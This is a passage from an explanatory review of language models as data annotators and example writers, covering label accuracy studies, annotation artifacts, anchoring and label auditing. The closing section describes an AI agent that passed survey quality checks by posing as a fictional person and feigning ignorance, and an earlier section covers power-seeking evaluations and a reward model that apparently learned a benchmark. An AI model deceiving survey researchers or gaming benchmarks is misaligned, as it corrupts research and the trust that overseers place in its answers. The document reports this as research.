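Even within a single dataset, whether a model can replace an annotator depends on the type of judgement. On the photographs of skin lesions, every model that Calderon and colleagues tested could replace an annotator for judgements about colour, such as whether the lesion had a bluish glow. The models struggled with judgements about shape, such as whether the lesion was asymmetrical. On the chatbot replies to LGBTQ teenagers, all the models passed when judging sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten qualities, several of which needed more emotional understanding or context.

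Models also tend to do better on common cases than on unusual ones. Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plural "they" and did worst on the singular, a newer use. Most uses in ordinary comments are plural, so the pronoun study projects that Kimi K3 would score 98.6% on a natural sample and the selected people 92.3%. That projection is misleading for a linguist studying singular "they", who is interested in the rare cases. The same study cites an earlier comparison on apologies, in which GPT-4 scored 92.7% and a person 95.4%. The person was much better at recognising when "sorry" was not an apology.

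GPT-5 did worse in the pronoun study when it could open the surrounding Reddit discussion. In one run, it was right on 94% of the comments where it didn't open the discussion and 84% of those where it did. It may have opened the discussion more often for difficult comments, but it also opened many discussions unnecessarily, and the extra text seems to have caused errors.

*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 146 students at a Spanish university on labelling long Spanish news articles. The students were asked to list and count the towns in an article, say whether it criticised the local government, and identify who made the criticism and who its target was. The models answered the same questions about all 210 articles. Every model, including GPT-3.5, the oldest, did better than the students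 on every task. The models also did better on difficult articles than the students did on easy ones.

To receive course credit, these students had to pass two attention checks and finish all three of their articles. Most knew Spanish politics better than a typical crowd worker would, but they had no reward for accuracy. The median student spent about 17 minutes reading the three articles and answering five questions about each. Finding enough students took 98 days, while each model finished within minutes and cost between $0.20 and $8.53 for two complete sets of answers.

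The Spanish and German results show that models can compete with human annotators in languages other than English. Language could still affect how they compare, since none of these studies gave annotators the same items in two languages. Spanish and German are also widely used online, so models have had plenty of text to learn from. The results are therefore little evidence of how models would perform in languages with far less written material.

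The source of the gold labels can decide the outcome of a comparison in advance. Bermejo and colleagues wrote their own gold labels, with one researcher answering first and a second reader checking. The two gave identical answers 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the question, and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues. The process was careful, but no model or student could outscore the experts, because the experts' own answers set the standard. On the first three questions, the best models matched the final labels at least 70% of the time, above the students and somewhat below the experts.

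The TikTok study has the opposite problem, because its gold labels came from crowd workers. The workers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile under the two-part question. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, like the comments on border control, but the workers may have missed hostility in others. The researchers acknowledge that experts would have to review the disputed topics to tell which were which.

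A task with an independently known answer avoids this difficulty. Bermejo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Törnberg in which annotators guessed a politician's party from a single tweet, in 11 countries and their local languages. The gold label was the politician's actual party. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a majority vote of political scientists.

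## Examples written by language models instead of people

When a language model labels tweets written by people, the main risk is a wrong label. If the model also writes the tweets, it may produce nearly the same tweet thousands of times, leave out whole subjects, or write examples that are too easy to test anything. Checking the labels one by one won't reveal these faults.

Writing also reverses the order of the work. An annotator starts from an item and picks a label, while a writer usually starts from a label and invents an item to fit it. Teams that use models as writers typically work in three steps:

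1. They prompt a model for an example with a given label, such as a statement that contradicts a given sentence.
2. They ask a second model, or the same one in a separate request, whether each draft fits its label and follows the instructions, and discard those that don't.
3. People check a sample of what is left.

Filtering the questions a language model writes can make a large difference. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write questions for two reading tests. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement, and DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. The original instructions for crowd workers gave poor results. With the first prompts written for the model, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions were valid. The researchers then had the model write eight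 questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. After several rounds of changes to the prompts and checks, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid.

The final check by hand has to be large enough to reveal faulty questions. All 16 DROP questions in the last small check were valid, but a sample of 16 from a set with 11% faulty questions would contain no faulty ones about one time in seven.

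### Shortcuts that people and models leave behind

People who write examples also fall into patterns. ChaosNLI took its pairs from two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For both, crowd workers read a context and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to guess the label from the statement alone, which should have given it almost no information about the label. The classifier was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

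The clues the model used are called annotation artifacts. Workers asked to write an incorrect statement often added "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a statement that might be correct, they often added a reason or an adjective such as "sad". For a correct statement, they often replaced a word such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample correct statement for two dogs running through a field.

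An artifact is a flaw in the dataset as a whole rather than a label error. Even if every example has the right label, a model that has learned the shortcuts can score well without comparing the two texts. DIIN, a strong inference model at the time, scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy examples may not help, because if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word becomes a clue to the other two labels.

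Language models, like crowd workers, can leave clues to the label in the statements they write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had models write new statements for a third of SNLI's training contexts, using the instructions its crowd workers had received. The researchers checked 300 labels from each source by hand, then trained a classifier to guess the labels from the statements alone.

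| Writer | Labels the researchers agreed with | Labels guessed from the statement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |

GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the crowd's but far easier to guess from the statement alone. Of the roughly 44,500 contradictions GPT-4 wrote, more than 10,000 contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". Each of those statements may well contradict its context, so a reviewer who saw only a few would find nothing wrong.

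A classifier trained on the crowd's statements correctly predicted 88% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 72% of the crowd's own. GPT-4's statements therefore seem to contain many of the same patterns as the crowd's, but more consistently. These were 2023 models whose output was not filtered, and searching for repeated phrases could have removed the most obvious clues.

### Models write and people label

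One way to use a model's writing without trusting its labels is to have people do the labelling. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built an inference dataset in this way, starting from MultiNLI:

1. They trained a model on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right answer had varied most during training. Such examples tend to be the most useful for learning.
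2. For each one, they found four others with the same label that the trained model represented similarly. They showed all five to GPT-3 and asked for new examples of the same kind.
3. A program discarded obvious failures and kept the half of the remaining drafts on which the trained model had been most undecided.
4. Two crowd workers labelled each draft, and could also revise or discard it.

One original example contained the inference that a 5% chance of being free of defects means a 95% chance of a defect. GPT-3 produced a new pair in which 1% of the seats were vacant and 99% were occupied. It also often failed, and in about a fifth of its 372,404 drafts the statement just repeated the context.

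The workers reviewed 118,724 drafts, and 107,885 examples went into the dataset. Only 3.5% of these were revised, partly because the researchers kept a revision only if both workers assigned to an example had revised it. In pilots, workers who revised freely had often reintroduced the familiar artifacts.

GPT-3 also often failed to write the type of example requested. The filter had kept equal numbers of drafts for the three labels, but workers labelled only 15% of the final examples as contradictions. More than half of the drafts meant as contradictions must therefore have been relabelled or discarded. Using the requested labels without checking them would have made the dataset very inaccurate.

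Liu and colleagues trained copies of one model on WANLI and on MultiNLI, which is nearly four times as large, and tested both on eight other inference datasets. The WANLI copy did better on all eight, five of which are in the table, but worse on MultiNLI itself.

| Test | What it contains | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | statements that share words with the context but may not follow from it | 78.1% | 89.3% |
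| QNLI | sentences that may or may not answer a question | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| Adversarial NLI | examples that people wrote to defeat models | 32.4% | 41.1% |
| NLI Diagnostics | hand-picked linguistic problems | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| FEVER-NLI | claims from fact-checking | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| MultiNLI | held-out examples from the same dataset | 90.3% | 80.2% |

The drop on MultiNLI may partly reflect the loss of its shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test of guessing labels from the statement alone, accuracy was 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on a MultiNLI subset of the same size. But WANLI has its own clues, including words such as "second" and "was" whose link to a label is hard to explain. It is also narrower in some ways, with the United States accounting for 46% of the places it mentions, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

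GPT-3's writing can't be credited with all of the improvement, because WANLI's workers had also passed a test that most applicants failed and received individual feedback. Choosing ambiguous examples doesn't fully explain the results either, because WANLI also beat an equally large set of MultiNLI's most ambiguous examples. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test each part of the process separately.

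The method also did not remove most of the cost of human work. Generating the drafts cost $678. At 12 cents per review and two reviews per draft, the workers' pay comes to about $28,500.

### Model-written tests of model behaviour

Model-written questions are common in AI safety research. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to generate 154 datasets that test how models behave, for example whether their answers express a desire for power. Crowd workers who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than with the labels in comparable human-written datasets.

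*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from a 2024 research training programme, re-examined the questions about risks from advanced AI. The set has about 24,500 questions in 16 categories, and people wrote roughly a third of them. For the rest, a model wrote each question with two possible answers, and a model determined in a separate request which answer showed the behaviour being tested.

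If the human-written and model-written questions in a category measured the same thing, a model should respond similarly to both. In at least 14 of the 16 categories, the responses differed significantly. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

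The team also found many faults in individual questions. Some answers contained hints, such as "(CORRECT)" or an instruction not to pick that option. Some items had no question, and others appeared more than ten times. In the categories for seeking power and wealth, the whole answer key was reversed. This alone could explain the extreme case. If Haiku's 88% came from a reversed key, the true figure would be 12%, which is 13 points below the figure for the human-written questions instead of 63 above it.

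The human-written questions were also an unreliable standard. GPT-4o mini graded both versions out of 10, giving the human-written questions an average of 7.2 and the model-written ones 8.1. The team's spot checks broadly supported these grades. But an average grade for individual questions doesn't show whether the set covers the right topics.

Topics seem to have mattered a great deal. The gap in responses shrank to 2 or 3 points only when the team generated new questions with a more recent model and also told it which topics the human-written questions covered. They left these topics out of their final datasets because the human writers had missed some relevant subjects. A small gap between the two versions therefore doesn't prove that a test is good, since both could omit the same subjects.

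### Logic formulas written by people and by GPT-4

Two datasets allow a more direct comparison of errors. Both pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every child has a mother". People wrote FOLIO, while GPT-4 generated MALLS, whose creators said people had checked the 1,000 items in its test set. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 275 items from FOLIO and the first 100 from the MALLS test set.

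Two reviewers with training in logic each reviewed half the items and then checked the other's half. For 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, they disagreed about whether the formula was correct, and they settled these cases by discussion. They did not count unconventional notation as an error if the dataset used it consistently. They marked a sentence as ambiguous if more than one formula was defensible.

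| | FOLIO (people) | MALLS (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect formula | 42.5% | 42% |
| – malformed, such as a missing bracket | 10.5% | 3% |
| – well formed but with the wrong meaning | 32% | 39% |
| Ambiguous sentence | 17.8% | 51% |

GPT-4 made fewer notation errors. A program can detect many of those, but formulas with the wrong meaning are harder to find. For example, one MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula states that a vacation includes them if it is relaxing. The people who checked the MALLS test set missed errors like this one, perhaps because a plausible draft is easy to accept.

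The similar totals are misleading because the items differ in length. Every MALLS item is a single sentence, but FOLIO's 275 items include 73 stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as incorrect if any sentence is wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that 18% of FOLIO's sentences are wrong, assuming one wrong sentence per faulty story. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being wrong, a chance of about 27% would produce the 117 faulty items. On both estimates, GPT-4's formulas were wrong considerably more often per sentence than FOLIO's, though the two sets of sentences may not be equally difficult.

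Correcting the formulas raised the scores of all three models tested:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

On FOLIO, Gemma's lead over the second-best model grew from 2.5 points to 12.7 after the errors were corrected. The errors had obscured most of the difference between the two models, though some of the increase may have come from the corrected list of symbols that the models were also given to use.

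Reviewing every formula takes a long time, so Brunello and colleagues tested having people check the suspect ones first. A model compares each formula with its sentence, judges it right, wrong or uncertain, and proposes a replacement if it judges it wrong or uncertain. People then review the uncertain formulas, then those judged wrong, then those judged right. With Gemma as the judge, 90% of the formulas were correct after people had reviewed about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. Reviewing in random order without the replacements, they would have had to review 76% of either dataset to reach 90%.

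Much of this gain comes from Gemma's replacements, which stay in the dataset even when nobody reviews them. In MALLS, 58% of the formulas were initially correct, so correcting 5% of the items could have raised that to at most 63%.

The test also simulated the reviewers and assumed that they corrected every item perfectly. Real reviewers would do worse, as the disagreements between the two experts suggest. Gemma's judgements were fairly reliable, however. It marked about half of the items as correct, and more than 97% of those were correct. Prompting the model to be sceptical worked less well than using neutral prompts.

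### Drafts in languages with little written material

The quality of a model's drafts depends heavily on the language. In *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) created 50,000 instructions with answers in each of Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, three West African languages. A model wrote the instructions in French, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated and answered them. A second Gemini model, with access to grammar rules, glossaries and 3,000 correct sentences, then checked the Zarma drafts. Native speakers reviewed only the drafts it had flagged or corrected.

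Keita and colleagues estimate that 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts needed correction, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-V3, 70% for GPT-4o and 95% for Llama 3 8B. Many of the errors were small but obvious to a native speaker. One Zarma sentence combined "tomorrow" with a past-tense verb. In random samples of 300 drafts per language, native speakers found problems in 28% of the Bambara drafts and 18% of the Fulfulde drafts. One Bambara draft contained a Hindi word and another contained a Russian word.

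The researchers assume that a person can review and correct a draft for $0.40, so reviewing all 50,000 would cost $20,000. They estimate that their method would cost $2,400, assuming 6,000 reviews. In practice the checker sent 7,098 Zarma drafts to people, which would cost about $2,840 at the same rate. The five people who did the work were volunteers.

The savings come from the 42,902 drafts that nobody read. Reviewers found about 5,100 faulty drafts among the rest. If 15% of all the drafts (7,500) were faulty, about 2,400 faulty ones remain in the dataset. The checks covered grammar and fluency but not facts, so a fluent answer could still be false.

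Keita and colleagues suggest that even Llama 3 8B could produce a good dataset for about $2,400. This is implausible, because the checker would have to repair more than 41,000 faulty drafts without help. A rough calculation shows how much the writing model matters. Suppose that the checker flags 80% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones, and that people repair everything it flags:

| Writing model | Faulty drafts | Drafts flagged, out of 50,000 | Cost of review | Faulty examples left |
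|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 10,250 | $4,100 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 13,750 | $5,500 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 29,500 | $11,800 | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 38,250 | $15,300 | 19% |

With the weakest model, people would review most of the dataset and nearly a fifth of it would still be faulty. That work and the remaining faults would far outweigh the few dollars saved by using a free model.

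The synthetic examples were still useful for training. Native speakers preferred a model trained on these examples to one trained on machine-translated instructions in 78% to 84% of cases, depending on the language. Both sets of training data were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how the examples compare with ones written by native speakers.

### Training data and test data

Synthetic examples have worked better for training models than for testing them. A training set can contain some faulty or easy examples and still improve a model, as WANLI did. In a test, each faulty question distorts the score, and questions that every model answers correctly don't show which model is better.

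For their 2025 reading tests, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and small edits to passages that change the answer. In a human-written example, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns but leaves his guitar and car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. In the edited passage, only the car survives. A model that understands the passage should answer both versions correctly.

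Sixteen language-technology researchers compared edits by GPT-4 Turbo with edits by people and generally preferred the synthetic ones, because those followed the guidelines more closely. But the synthetic versions of the tests were easier for models than the originals, and the models' ranking changed. The ranking differed most when a model had to answer every version of a passage correctly to get credit. Gill and colleagues think the researchers preferred the synthetic edits because these were simpler, which would also explain why the tests were easier.

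A team could ask a model for harder questions and keep only those that models fail. But this would also raise the share of questions with wrong gold labels, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, and people would have to check the answers because the model that wrote the questions can't reliably answer them.

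## People and language models labelling together

A language model can suggest labels for people to confirm, label everything and pass the uncertain items to people, or check people's labels for mistakes. Some crowd workers also use language models without telling the researchers who pay them, so labels that appear to be human may come partly from a model.

### When people see the model's label first

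Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how language models' suggestions affect annotators, using 410 crowd workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. There were 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and workers could choose several or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while the others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either in a list below the text or already highlighted in the form.

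The suggestions saved no time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 91 seconds with suggestions, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but did no better on the test questions that checked whether they understood the task.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels also adopted most of them. Only 40% of these labels had majority support among workers who did not see the suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% among workers who did, depending on how the form displayed them. Seeing the suggestions therefore led a majority to choose roughly 70% to 80% of the suggested labels that an unaided majority would have left out. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

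People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a bias known as anchoring. Anchoring can change a study's findings as well as individual labels. In one study, unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, workers found 19, which made reliance on data one of the more common motives.

The experiment doesn't show which count is closer to the truth, because Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to compare with. Someone who has to keep 20 labels in mind will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. Experts might also resist wrong suggestions better than crowd workers. But the people who checked GPT-4's logic formulas for the MALLS dataset missed many errors too.

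### Testing a model on labels it suggested

Testing a model against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions is circular, because the suggestions anchor their choices. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers, but the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

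A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a task has two possible labels, annotators working alone are right on 80% of items, and all errors are independent. Model A is right on 70% of items and Model B on 85%. The annotators then see Model A's labels and accept them without further thought on a random half of the items.

| | True accuracy | Score against unaided labels | Score against labels assisted by Model A |
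|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 62% | 81% |
| Model B | 85% | 71% | 68% |

The suggestions lower the accuracy of the annotators' labels from 80% to 75%, but they raise Model A's score by 19 points, which puts it ahead of the better model. Annotators would also agree more often because they all saw the same suggestions. Agreement is the usual check on reliability, so the less accurate labels would seem more reliable.

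The simplest remedy is to hide the model's label until the person has answered. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, followed this order at Duolingo, a language-learning company. One annotator for each of 11 languages judged what short sentences reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model's label differed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

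This order does not bring the hoped-for saving, because a person still has to label every item from scratch. The model only helps to decide which labels to check again. Gao and colleagues did not measure how much anchoring they avoided, and GPT-4o probably still influenced the annotators, since it had helped to develop their guidelines.

### Sending only the uncertain items to people

A team saves more if people never look at most of the items. Usually, the model labels every item and gives each label a confidence score, and people re-label the items with the lowest scores. *Want to Reduce Labeling Cost? GPT-3 Can Help* (Wang et al., 2021) is an early example. It reported savings of 50% to 96% compared with human labelling, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026).

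Routing fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose that a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 items and is unsure about 200. People re-label those 200 and get 5% of them wrong, which leaves 10 errors there. The result depends on where the model's errors were:

| | Errors among 800 confident labels | Errors among 200 uncertain labels | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usually unsure when wrong | 24 | 76 | 34 |
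| Model often confident when wrong | 84 | 16 | 94 |

In the first case, routing takes a fifth of the human work and leaves fewer errors than the 50 that people would make if they labelled all 1,000 items. In the second, the same amount of human work removes only six errors. The two models have the same overall accuracy, so a team can't tell which case it is in unless it also checks some of the confident labels.

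When people review only the labels that a model is unsure of, they are especially likely to miss systematic errors, which models can make with high confidence. If the team knows which label the model tends to apply wrongly, it can have people review the items with that label instead. In Sharma, Jain and colleagues' *Council of LLMs* (2026), for example, models found most of the propaganda in news articles and social media posts but also flagged much that wasn't propaganda. People could correct many of these mistakes by reviewing only the flagged passages. The study found that people and models together were more accurate than models alone.

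Yi replaced the model's confidence with agreement between two models from different companies. The task was to copy doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. It worked as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen model each transcribed the page. If they agreed on a field, such as an address, the program accepted it. If not, a person looked at the page and both answers and decided.
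2. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 did the same with another person.
3. The program compared the two sets of results, and a final reviewer settled the remaining differences.

On a test page with 380 fields, the individual models got 4% to 14% of the words wrong. After a person settled the disagreements within each pair of models, the error rate was 3.0% for one pair and 0.8% for the other, and the final review reduced it to 0.3%. The two people handled 70 and 100 fields and the reviewer corrected 16, so people made about half as many decisions as there were fields on the page.

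One of the two remaining errors shows the method's weakness. The directory splits the surname Taibout over two lines, and three of the four models read the hyphen as a faded letter and wrote "Taitbout". Claude and Qwen, which formed one pair, agreed on this spelling, so nobody checked it. In the other pair, Grok misread the name differently, so the name went to a person, who also chose "Taitbout". The two pairs' results then matched, so the error never reached the reviewer.

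Yi calculates that two models with error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% should both be wrong on at most 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.4%, of the fields, which assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors had the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on sentence pairs, both models would be wrong on about 2.6% of the fields. The program would still catch some of these errors, because two wrong transcriptions are less likely to match than two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question.

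Yi then used the method to build a dataset of 13,595 fields, and each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of them. But the dataset contains only 60 of the 210 columns of print that the models transcribed, which Yi selected partly because the models agreed on them. Across all 210 columns, the pairs agreed on 80% and 75% of the fields. A person checked 60 fields on which the models had agreed and found no errors, but with a sample that small, up to about 5% of the accepted fields could be wrong.

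### Using models to find wrong labels

When people have already labelled a dataset, a model can flag the labels that look wrong. Examples include the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, Brunello and colleagues' method for the logic formulas in FOLIO, and an AI agent that reviews tests of database queries.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models to choose which labels to recheck in four datasets labelled for whether a text is consistent with its source. GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B judged 160 examples from each dataset with four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the models' verdict differed from the original label, without seeing the verdict or the label.

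In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the researchers agreed that this label was correct.

| Dataset | Texts judged | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
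| BEGIN | replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Overall, the original label was wrong in only about 46% of the disagreements, so replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have made the datasets worse. But where the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the original labels were wrong. A team could therefore find many errors quickly by starting with the disagreements where confidence was highest.

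The reviewers' verdicts are uncertain too. They initially agreed on 76% of the disputed examples, a kappa of 0.49, and on 93% after discussion.

Nahum and colleagues also had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of 400 examples. The workers' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.07), and their majority labels were close to random compared with the corrected ones. The models' labels had an F1 score of 0.83, and the four models agreed with each other far more than the workers did (a kappa of 0.52). However, the workers had met only minimal entry requirements, and those who labelled more examples tended to do better.

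Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model trained on examples with the original kind of labels, fell from 76% to 73%. In a ranking of nine models by a related measure, GPT-4 moved from third to first and DeBERTa-v3 from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 may have dropped because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

The method also favours the language models. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so when the models made the same mistake as an annotator, the mistake stayed in the gold labels and was scored as correct. GPT-4o's score still rose from 74% to 83%, although it had not helped to choose the examples for review, but it probably shares many of GPT-4's errors.

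For training data, the researchers let the program change labels without human review. When they reversed the labels that the models confidently rejected, a small model trained on the data improved by up to 4%. Reversing the same number of labels at random did not help.

### Labels that stronger models reject

A large collection of test results can also help identify wrong gold labels. Stronger models are more likely than weak ones to give the gold label on a sound question, but they may be less likely to give it when it is wrong, because weak models sometimes pick it by guessing.

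Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a statistical test. Item response theory comes from the study of human exams, and estimates people's ability and the properties of each question together. In the version they used, the probability that a model gives the gold label is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The value *a* determines how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability approaches *c* for very weak models and *d* for very strong ones. On a sound question *d* should be close to 1, however difficult the question is.

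The program first estimates each model's ability, using questions on which better models generally do better. It then fits two curves to the results for each question, one with *d* fixed at 1 and one with *d* fixed at 0. When *d* is 0, the probability falls as ability rises. With four options, *c* at 0.25 and *a* at 1, the curves give:

| Model's ability | Chance of giving the gold label if *d* = 1 | Chance if *d* = 0 |
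|---|---|---|
| 2 below the question's difficulty | 34% | 22% |
| Equal to it | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 above it | 91% | 3% |

The program flags a question if the falling curve fits the models' answers better than the rising one, and ranks the flagged questions by how much better that curve fits. It does not flag a difficult question if the strongest models do better on it than the rest.

Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. The program flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong or debatable gold label, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 highest-ranked questions, leaving out debatable cases, 95% had a wrong gold label. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the gold label did nearly as well, at 91.5%, so most of the information comes from the strongest models.

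Those percentages depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which were based on several strong models' assessments of each answer. People reviewed only some of the flagged questions, and they thought GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a gold label that was debatable. Since the program looks for answers that strong models reject, a strong model is likely to agree with it even when all of them are wrong. A question with a tempting wrong answer that only capable models produce gives results that look like those of a mislabelled question. Land and Bikel therefore treat the ranking as a list for people to review.

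The method also needs many models of varying ability. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 questions were mislabelled, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. But if a benchmark's maintainers have kept the results for each question, they can use the method without collecting new answers, and repeat the analysis whenever stronger models appear.

Many of the wrong labels came from automatic rules. Fewer than 1% of the questions in a multiple-choice mathematics test were flagged, compared with 32% in the hardest chat category of RM-Bench, which tests models that judge chatbot replies. In another set of paired replies, the "better" answer to a question about Japanese business etiquette stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors were copied from older datasets into newer ones without rechecking.

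The wrong labels can also help identify models that may have learned the test itself. On the preference questions, Skywork-Reward-V2 gave the gold label for 78% of the items the program had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### Crowd workers who use language models

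Researchers who want unaided human answers may be getting a language model's answers instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text (cited in Xu and Malkin, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). The estimate came from a program trained to recognise model-written text and from keystroke records, which can show whether a worker typed or pasted an answer.

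The same team later tried to prevent this by blocking copy and paste and showing the text as an image. These measures reduced the use of models but didn't end it. Up to 24% of workers still used one after the researchers asked them not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

Xu and Malkin's experiment suggests that workers' use of language models depends more on the platform than on the survey's rules. In July and August 2025, the researchers paid 250 people in the United States to answer a short survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected more than 80% of the Mechanical Turk workers of using a language model for at least one written answer, compared with under 10% on Prolific. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no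 sign that anyone had. Blocking copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, but the answers got worse.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. They also counted anyone who had only asked a chatbot to correct their grammar as a model user, because the result looks the same as an answer the chatbot wrote. Pasting alone is even weaker evidence, because people can have other reasons to copy or paste. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to do so on a page with an open question.

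*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models, usually because of the writing style or because workers finished unusually fast. More than half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

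Most of this evidence concerns written answers. A worker who asks a chatbot for a label and then clicks on it leaves no text to analyse, so the extent of the problem in ordinary labelling is harder to measure. Such copying could turn a study meant to compare people with models into a comparison between two models. It probably doesn't explain why Nahum and colleagues' workers did so badly, because workers who had copied their labels from a good language model would have agreed with each other much more often.

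### Automated respondents

An AI agent can also complete the whole task without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that answered surveys as a consistent fictional person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard quality checks. These included instructions to choose a particular answer, logic puzzles, and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that a model can answer but most people can't, so the agent had to pretend not to know the answers.

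In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing these checks is much easier than earning money on a well-run platform. Prolific and similar companies verify devices, follow each account over time and look for unusual patterns across surveys, and an agent would have to get through all of this repeatedly. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound because Westwood showed what an agent can do without establishing how many are taking surveys.

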